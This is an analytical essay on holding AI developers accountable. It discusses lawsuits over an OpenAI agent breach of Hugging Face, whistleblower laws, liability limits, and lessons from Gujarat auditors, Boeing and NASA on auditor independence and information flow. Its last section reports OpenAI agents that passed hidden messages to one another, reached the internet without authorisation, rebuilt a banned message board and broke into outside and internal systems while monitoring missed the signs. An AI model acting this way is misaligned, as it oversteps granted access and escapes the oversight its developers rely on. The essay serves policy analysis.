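LASST sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on its own behalf, not as a class action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and it relies on a state law in force since January 2026 that stops a defendant from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". California's Unfair Competition Law also requires private plaintiffs such as LASST to show that they have lost money or property. LASST argues that responding to the incident diverted its work and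 resources, as Lotz reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). This argument has some support, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. Even if LASST wins, the Unfair Competition Law offers private plaintiffs an injunction or their money back, but no damages.

The four advocacy groups have sued under the same law but have a harder case to make, because much of it concerns harm that has not yet occurred. Their main evidence is what the companies' leaders have said publicly about the danger. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers were sceptical about suits of this kind. Suing all five companies is sensible, though, because an order against all of them would at least treat the leading American developers alike.

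California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a stronger position because a public prosecutor doesn't have to show a loss. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing. The fines are $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would owe $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements or the people who received them. The injunction and surrender of profits described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) matter more than the fines to a company of OpenAI's size.

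The Federal Trade Commission can investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission first demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demand for executives' testimony came on the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs models. Those would be real consequences, but the commission's powers are better suited to a company that lied to its customers than to one that honestly described a reckless release.

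### What insiders may report

People can't sue over a decision they don't know about, and employees may be the only people who know that a company skipped a test. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing staff for reporting certain things to certain people.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report, and to whom | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority to act | Most other staff, contractors, and reports to journalists or outside evaluators |
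| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act, to the company or the authorities, and in some cases to the public | Dangers that break no rule |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bills) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses and serious dangers to the public, to officials, Congress or managers | Reports to journalists or outside evaluators |

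SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a warning about a smaller hack might not qualify. An engineer on another team who finds a hidden test result would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects all employees, but only when they report illegal conduct. SB 53's omission of outside evaluators is also a problem because, by one account, OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it fired in October was about how they had communicated with METR.

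SB 53 gives directors some help. It requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. With such a channel, OpenAI's directors might have learned about the GPT-4 test in India without a chance meeting in a hallway.

The European directive is the most generous of the three. A whistleblower can go to the press if the authorities have not acted within a set period, usually three months, or if the danger to the public is imminent. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. But most frontier researchers work in the United States under American contracts, so probably few of them could use it.

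Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Senate version of the federal bill in May 2025. It would protect someone who reports a serious danger even when the company has broken no law, which matters because few laws cover the field. Like the other pending bills, it expires if Congress does not pass it before January.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Even with perfect information, courts can't make a company pay more than it has, a limit that the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". If a catastrophe has probability p and would cost H, and the company's assets A are less than H, the company's expected payment is at most p × A, while society's expected loss is p × H.

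Take some purely illustrative numbers:

- the company's assets, A, are $100 billion
- the possible harm, H, is $1 trillion
- the probability, p, is 1%

The company's expected payment is at most 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Society's expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If three more months of testing would remove the risk but cost the company $3 billion in lost sales, society would gain a net $7 billion from the delay. But the company would lose $3 billion to avoid an expected payment of at most $1 billion, so it has a financial reason to release the model without the extra testing.

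A court would easily find that release negligent. Under a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Here the precaution would have cost $3 billion, well below the expected harm of $10 billion. The company would deserve to lose the case, but the prospect of losing would not have changed its decision to release.

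Executives may be more careful than this arithmetic implies, because they could lose their own reputations and lives. The problem also disappears for smaller harms. If the worst outcome cost $50 billion, the company could pay for all of it, and its expected payment would match society's expected loss. Liability is therefore a reasonable main safeguard against most of the damage AI does, but it fails for the very large harms that make people want someone to have the authority to stop training or deployment.

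### Raising the expected bill

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay claims against the company. If the law required $300 billion of cover on top of the company's own assets, a fair premium would be 1% of that, or $3 billion a year if we treat p as the annual risk. Adding the company's own exposure of $1 billion brings the cost of the risk to $4 billion, so the $3 billion of testing would be worth buying. The insurer would have to understand the tests well enough to lower the premium for a company that ran them.

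Probably no one would sell enough insurance to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to the advocacy groups' filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite one. American nuclear power has a partial solution. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, which together provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at about that level and leaves Congress to deal with anything beyond it. A similar pool for AI would make companies take more care, but the public would still carry the largest risks.

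In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy, in which courts would award extra damages when a company causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that it pays for the risk while it still can. In the example, the company's expected payment falls short of society's expected loss by $9 billion. If the probability of such a near miss were 20%, an extra $45 billion in damages would close the gap, since 20% of $45 billion is $9 billion, and the company could afford to pay it.

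American courts are unlikely to award such sums without new legislation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. If a court treated the whole $100 million that Hugging Face requested as its loss, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $900 million, a fiftieth of the award required in the example. Large awards for near misses would also give companies a strong reason to hide such incidents.

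### Proving the cause

A duty to keep records would make it harder for companies to hide evidence. A legislature could require them to preserve test results, logs of what their agents did and the reasons for each release, and let courts presume that any missing records would have counted against the company. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, go some way towards this. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a defect caused the injury when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The rules cover software, including AI, but only once a company has put it on the market, so they do little about models in training or internal use.

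The cause of the Hugging Face breach was easy to establish because OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. The cause of an engineered epidemic would be far harder to prove. The attacker might have used two companies' models, a textbook and years of laboratory experience. The victims would have to show that the attack would have failed without one particular model and that better safeguards would have stopped it, and the company would blame the attacker. California's ban on the "autonomous AI" defence does not stop a company from disputing the cause in these ways.

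Criminal law may be no easier to use. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that the main British hacking offence requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, so it may not cover a company that carelessly released a dangerous system.

A company would expect to pay even less if victims might fail to prove their case. If they could prove it only half the time, the company in the example would expect to pay at most $500 million, a twentieth of society's expected loss.

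### Asking the public first

Damages also cannot compensate people killed in a catastrophe, so there is a democratic argument for consulting the public beforehand. Dario Amodei has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, a figure that the advocacy groups quote in their complaint. Few of the people facing that risk agreed to let a handful of executives accept it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement that it was safe.

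The democratic argument is hard to reconcile with permissionless innovation, although both give the public a larger role than officials. In Thierer's account, customers judge a product after its release, by buying it or leaving. The democratic argument gives people who never buy anything a say before the company takes the risk.

Elections are a blunt way to give the public a say over frontier AI, because a voter can't separate a candidate's view of training runs from everything else on the ballot. Citizens' assemblies are more precise. Organisers choose members of the public by lot, let them question experts and ask them for a recommendation. Ireland's assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion in 2017, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. AI companies have tried public consultation on smaller matters. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to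 help write principles for a chatbot and trained a model on the result, but it didn't ask them whether it should train its next frontier model.

A law could give the public a firmer role in these decisions by requiring a company to publish its plan before a very large training run and reply to objections. American agencies already do something similar when a project might damage the environment, and courts can send a decision back if an agency ignored a serious problem. With the same procedure for AI, judges could rule before any harm occurred on whether the company had dealt with the objections.

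Critics complain with good reason that environmental reviews have delayed useful projects for years. A public plan might also reveal secrets to rivals or attackers. An assembly that met every year or two to decide how much risk was acceptable would cause much less delay than a public review of every model, but someone would still have to work out whether a particular release was within the limit.

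## Can a forum judge those who appoint and pay it?

Anyone who decides whether a release is safe enough depends on someone else for the appointment and the pay. Defenders of company boards and hired auditors argue that auditors depend on their credibility and would lose most of it by approving a dangerous model. They add that directors and accountants have professional duties, which most of them take seriously. Critics reply that a company will choose judges it expects to be lenient and keep the ones whose verdicts it likes. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, argues that even honest accountants struggle to stay impartial about a client whose interests they share.

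Four economists have tested what happens when the same factory auditors start getting their work and money from someone else. The camp that thinks reputation and duty already keep auditors honest should expect their reports to hardly change, while the camp that thinks dependence affects the verdict should expect harsher reports.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's more polluting factories had been required to submit an environmental audit every year. A private auditor visited each factory in the study in three seasons, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the regulator.

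Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

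The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists chose about half of them at random for a reformed system, which had four parts:

- The economists assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report showed.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
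- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system, where the auditors did not know this might happen. The economists could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

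| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Auditors in the old system reported that only 7% of dust readings broke the limit, but the re-checks put the figure at 59%. The reforms removed most of the false reports.

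Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. The results held when the economists compared each firm with itself, with the same firm reporting more pollution at factories that had not hired it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that professional character keeps auditors honest, because a firm's character presumably did not change from one factory to the next.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings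 or orders to cut off its power, compared with less than 10% for factories less than 50% over the limit. Owners seem to have cut pollution where an honest report would have led to a severe penalty.

The experiment tested the reforms together, so it can't show how much random assignment or pooled pay would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Without re-checks, an auditor with a guaranteed fee could have kept the money and done no more work. The result supports the critics' view that dependence distorts verdicts, but it also suggests that independent auditors need checking.

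### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Gujarat's audit firms were small, and a famous firm has more to lose if its reputation suffers. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but they add that recent American history suggests this incentive is not enough without a regulator.

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts in separate partnerships. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies the following August, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

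Enron's fees made up well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had good reason to give up the client to protect its reputation. But the partner in charge of the audit depended on Enron far more than the firm did. A firm's concern for its reputation protects the public only if the people who make its judgments stand to lose as much from a bad one as the firm does.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Independent directors, rather than managers, now hire a public company's auditor and set the fee, which the company still pays. An auditor can't sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits, and the lead partner must change every five years. The act also created a board that inspects audit firms and can fine them. It did not make companies change audit firms, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour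 of that.

Some evidence suggests that the inspections helped. Some countries barred the American inspectors, so a 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors who were open to inspection with auditors who were not. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This is better evidence for re-checking auditors than for changing who pays them. Problems remain common. In 2023 the inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits inspected, although the inspectors deliberately pick risky audits.

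### From factories to AI models

An AI company that hires its own auditor is in much the same position as a factory in Gujarat's old system. It may prefer an auditor who concludes that a model falls just below the level of danger that would require costly safeguards. Four differences affect how far the experiment's results apply to AI.

Pollution is easier to measure than the quality of AI safeguards. A second laboratory can repeat a dust reading, and a second evaluator can repeat some AI tests, such as whether a model can break into a particular system. But much of an AI audit is a judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough, and the field has no settled method for making it. If honest experts disagree widely, a re-check will not show whether an auditor was biased.

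Frontier AI also has far fewer auditors than Gujarat, where between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in each year of the experiment. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. Auditors could still be chosen by lot from three or four candidates, but they may need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor must put that much work into learning about a client.

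Gujarat's auditors also had very low standards before the reforms. METR has published criticism of companies that gave it access, which few of those auditors would have done, so similar reforms would probably improve AI audits less than they improved Gujarat's.

The last difference is the most worrying because the White House accord has no regulator to enforce it. Factories cut pollution where the regulator was likely to punish them, so without that threat, even an honest audit might change little.

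### Boeing's employees and the aviation regulator

Paying the judge from public funds does not make it independent if it relies on the company's employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American airliner. It has too few staff to check everything, so the law lets it delegate checks to "authorised representatives", who act for the FAA while working for the manufacturer. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

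The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air.

Boeing had a strong reason to play MCAS down. It had agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each aircraft it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million or more.

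| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes four seconds. | At least four representatives knew. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. | A representative agreed to the plan. The committee found no evidence that the FAA heard of it. |
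| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. | Hours later, at Boeing's request, the FAA approved the removal of MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials involved learned of the redesign only after the first crash. |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about MCAS and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues discounted them. | The representative did not pass the concerns on. |
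| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that an alert for conflicting sensor readings did not work on most of the aircraft. | A representative accepted a plan to fix it in 2020. Boeing acknowledged the fault only after the first crash. |

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly.

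Professional duty had some effect on Boeing's representatives. Some recognised the danger and objected, but only inside the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. *Who Can Say No?* recommends that the pay and promotion of whoever challenges a decision should not depend on its going ahead. Boeing's representatives did not meet that condition, and in many cases no rule required them to tell the FAA what they knew.

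The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes capture at the FAA, even though the agency's managers drew public salaries and did not work for Boeing. They sided with Boeing against their own technical experts over a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

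Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That complaint does little to weaken the findings in the table, because many of them come from Boeing's own emails and test records. A better argument in defence of delegation is that aviation authorities around the world use it, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Delegation evidently works much of the time, but it failed here on a new system that could bring down an aircraft, the sort of design the FAA had meant to examine itself.

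Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve individual representatives, manufacturers must disclose information critical to safety, and the FAA can penalise companies that pressure representatives. An AI law could quite easily copy the duty to disclose, so that an evaluator inside a company would have to tell the regulator about a dangerous result even if the company preferred not to.

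### Boeing's directors

Most of Boeing's directors came from outside the company, and the board could dismiss the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. But Muilenburg also chaired the board until October 2019, so he ran the meetings of the directors who were supposed to judge his work.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, and the judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed most of the case against them to proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Delaware Court of Chancery, 2021). *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (The D&O Diary, 2021) reports that Zurn found the shareholders had made a sufficient case that the board had set up no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and had ignored warning signs between the first crash and the second. No board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety,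 and the full board did not discuss it regularly.

Zurn was deciding before any trial whether the case could continue, so she had to assume the shareholders' allegations were true. But the allegations drew heavily on the board's own papers. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) explains that Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if it was missing from the documents Boeing had produced. A majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability on all but one of the claims, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, though Zurn dismissed the claims against the company's officers.

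The ruling is only weak evidence that dependence corrupts directors. It does not show that they kept quiet to protect their seats, and they may have assumed that the engineers were handling safety. But it is good evidence that formal independence is not enough, since outside directors can neglect a danger as thoroughly as insiders. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) places the case among recent ones in which the court has found that independent directors may be personally liable for failing to oversee a company's core risks.

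### Who paid for the failure

Boeing paid the most. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) put the company's losses in the billions of dollars. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. About a tenth of that was a fine, and most of the rest went to airlines. The FAA's own penalties before the crashes were much smaller. A 2015 settlement over earlier quality and safety problems cost Boeing $12 million, with another $24 million due if it broke the terms. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profits during the period when most of the violations occurred.

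Individuals faced much lighter consequences. Muilenburg lost his job in December 2019 and left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. The directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement of the shareholders' case. The money went to Boeing, because the shareholders had sued on its behalf, and the victims' families received none of it. Prosecutors charged one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

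These outcomes weaken the argument from reputation. Andersen's collapse shows that failing as a judge can destroy a firm, but Boeing's directors kept their money, and the FAA is still the regulator. Someone who joins an AI company's board could reasonably conclude that overlooking a danger carries little personal risk.

### Auditors, trustees and directors in AI

A company can influence its judges at four points, and a good design needs to separate the judges from the company at each.

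| Decision | How a company could use it | Where AI companies stand |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Choose someone likely to be lenient | Companies hire their own auditors under the accord. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. |
| Pay | Make the judge afraid of losing income | The accord has no central pool for auditors. Anthropic's trustees hold no financial stake in the company. |
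| Renewal | Reward a favourable verdict with another term | The accord sets no fixed term for auditors. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. |
| Dismissal | Remove the judge before an unwelcome verdict | Nothing in the accord protects an auditor from dismissal. Only OpenAI's foundation can remove the company's directors, but most of them also sit on the foundation's board. |

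Auditors under the accord have the least protection. The accord's deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before the independent board committee is due to meet. Where the committee is new, managers will probably have chosen the auditor before it first meets, and Sarbanes-Oxley took that choice away from managers. The companies could fix this by letting the committee confirm or replace the auditor. They should also restrict their other business with the auditor, since a ban on owning shares doesn't cover a commercial tie like Accenture's with Anthropic.

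Anthropic's trustees are better protected, because managers can't threaten their investments or choose their successors. But a group that elects its own members may keep choosing people who think alike. Anthropic's 2023 design also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so trustees who used those powers against the shareholders' interests might lose them. An outside body could nominate several qualified candidates for each vacancy and draw lots among them, which would make it harder to fill the trust with friends of the company.

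Shared directors undo most of the separation between OpenAI's foundation and its company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was on both boards when the company restructured in October 2025, so he helped govern the body that was supposed to supervise him. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two directors who serve only on the foundation's board, are better placed to judge the company. But even they help run a charity that owned about 26% of the company at the restructuring, so the foundation has less to give away when a delayed release lowers the company's value. The rule against weighing shareholders' interests in safety decisions is meant to address this conflict, but it is hard to enforce.

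### Evidence that would settle the point

The six companies that signed the accord could run a version of the Gujarat experiment. Six companies are too few to compare with one another, but an audit of one model can include dozens of tests. Each company could divide its tests at random between the auditor it hired and one paid from a shared pool, and a third team could repeat a fifth of the tests. If the hired auditors reported clearly fewer failures, the critics would be right about AI as well. If the results matched over several models, defenders of hired auditors would have much better evidence than they have now.

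Planting faults would be a better test. Duflo and colleagues mention a proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever employs an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This is fairly easy to do with a model, though hard with a river. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams asked to find it succeeded. That experiment tested only skill, because no team stood to lose a client by reporting the fault. Repeating it with auditors who want their contracts renewed would also test their independence.

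Nobody can assign boards or trustees at random, so evidence about them will have to come from records. Companies would need to publish the terms of each appointment, and when and why each member left. Researchers could then see whether members who objected to a release lost their seats more often than those who approved it. With so few companies, it might take a decade to see a pattern.

Comparisons between auditors could produce results sooner. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. Researchers could likewise compare the British AI Security Institute's findings on a model with those of an auditor hired by the model's developer.

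## Can a forum learn enough in time?

An independent forum can still fail if it hears about a danger too late. Defenders of company boards say only a company's own staff understand its models well enough to spot trouble, so oversight should stay close to them. Critics agree that the staff know most, but say their knowledge often doesn't reach the people who decide.

NASA's two space shuttle disasters are a good test of the defenders' view. The agency and its contractors employed some of the best engineers in the world, and investigators later established in detail who had known what.

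### The seals on Challenger

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber rings were meant to seal the gap between two sections. The rings stiffened in the cold, and this was NASA's coldest shuttle launch.

The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger disaster, reported in 1986 that engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had criticised the booster joint in the late 1970s. An O-ring from the joint came back damaged from the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned managers in writing that a failure could be fatal. NASA's headquarters received a briefing the next month. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough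 to require a repair before the next flight, but the presenters had concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, asked whether Thiokol wanted NASA to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. Boisjoly testified that NASA normally expected a contractor to prove a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove it was unsafe.

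Marshall's managers considered the matter settled and did not mention the warning to Arnold Aldrich or Jesse Moore, the more senior officials who cleared the launch. The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

The example of Boisjoly and the other engineers supports half of the defenders' claim, because they understood the danger better than any outsider. But their analysis had a gap, because the discussion that night concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and those flights alone showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four launches with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. An outsider who knew statistics but nothing about rockets could have asked for data on the undamaged flights.

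### The foam on Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing. NASA staff saw the strike on film the next day. On 1 February Columbia broke apart as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven people on board died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that foam had come off on more than 80% of the shuttle flights for which NASA had pictures. Managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a piece of foam dented a booster, and NASA launched two more shuttles, the second being Columbia, before it had resolved that case.

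While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get military images of the wing. Managers turned down or dropped the requests because nobody had shown that the images were essential, though the engineers needed them to find out how bad the damage was. The board observed that the engineers again had to prove that the situation was dangerous, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of possible "grave hazards" but did not send it because he was unwilling to bypass his superiors.

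The schedule added pressure. NASA had promised to complete a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, worried that the foam might delay later launches.

The short oral summary that Ham's team heard also left out most of the engineers' doubt about their damage estimate. The engineers were unsure of the estimate because their software was based on tests of far smaller pieces of foam. After the accident, investigators fired foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

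The board judged that rescuing the crew with another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage within about the first week of the mission.

### NASA's outside panel

NASA had an outside safety body throughout. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Its part-time members could inspect any NASA programme and advise the agency's head.

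The Rogers Commission found that the panel's work had not been specific or immediate enough to prevent the Challenger accident. The same was largely true before the Columbia accident in 2003. Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the panel, told Congress in April 2002 that he had never been so concerned about shuttle safety, but his concern was ageing equipment and tight budgets over the following years, not the next few flights. The panel was right to worry, but its members covered the whole agency and were not in the meetings about the seals or the foam, and NASA did not need to consult them before a launch.

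The panel's record counts against outsiders who visit occasionally and write annual reports. It is weaker evidence against embedded evaluators, who could read the engineers' messages as they arrived.

### Why experts stop seeing a danger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, engineers and managers together redefined the damage as an acceptable risk, a process Vaughan called "the normalization of deviance". The people involved mostly followed the rules, and Thiokol's engineers had approved earlier flights.

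Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which the way an organisation divides its work hides information even when nobody intends it to. Each group sees only part of a problem, and reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy. As a result, estimates of the risk can differ widely. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

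The engineers did protest on the night before the launch. Vaughan argues that NASA's culture demanded numbers, and that the engineers had a strong suspicion supported by incomplete data.

If Vaughan is right, sending directors more documents will not help much, because the documents may already describe the danger as acceptable. Someone has to ask why it became acceptable, and a newcomer is more likely to do so. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its assumptions, so it would make sense to rotate them.

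### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

OpenAI had much less time than NASA had. During training and security tests, its agents left messages for one another and reached the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. They later broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the longer technical report, and Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) adds what people close to the investigation remembered.

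| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the unauthorised message board, and agents reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity | On-call staff, who decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an internal service failed | The leaders in charge, who did not know about the message board |
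| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which contained the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to its agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI's investigators |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | The public |

About eight weeks passed between the team's first observations and OpenAI's discovery that it was responsible. The delay mattered most in early July, when OpenAI's leaders repaired the service and restarted the tests without knowing what the team had seen in May. Within days, the agents had built a new message board. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI made the connection only after the victim, Hugging Face, published a blog post, so that post may have done more to inform OpenAI than any internal report.

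This supports the critics, because information inside the company did not reach the people who needed it. It also weakens the defenders' claim that insiders understand what they see. Boisjoly knew that the seals could kill people, but OpenAI says that in early July it did not yet understand what the message board meant for its ability to contain the agents. Axios quotes OpenAI as admitting that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

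Other staff had already warned about monitoring in general. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries a New York Times report on two employees who emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that the company added no safeguards. The reply resembles the schedule pressure at NASA. The Times saw the messages, so its account does not rest on memory alone.

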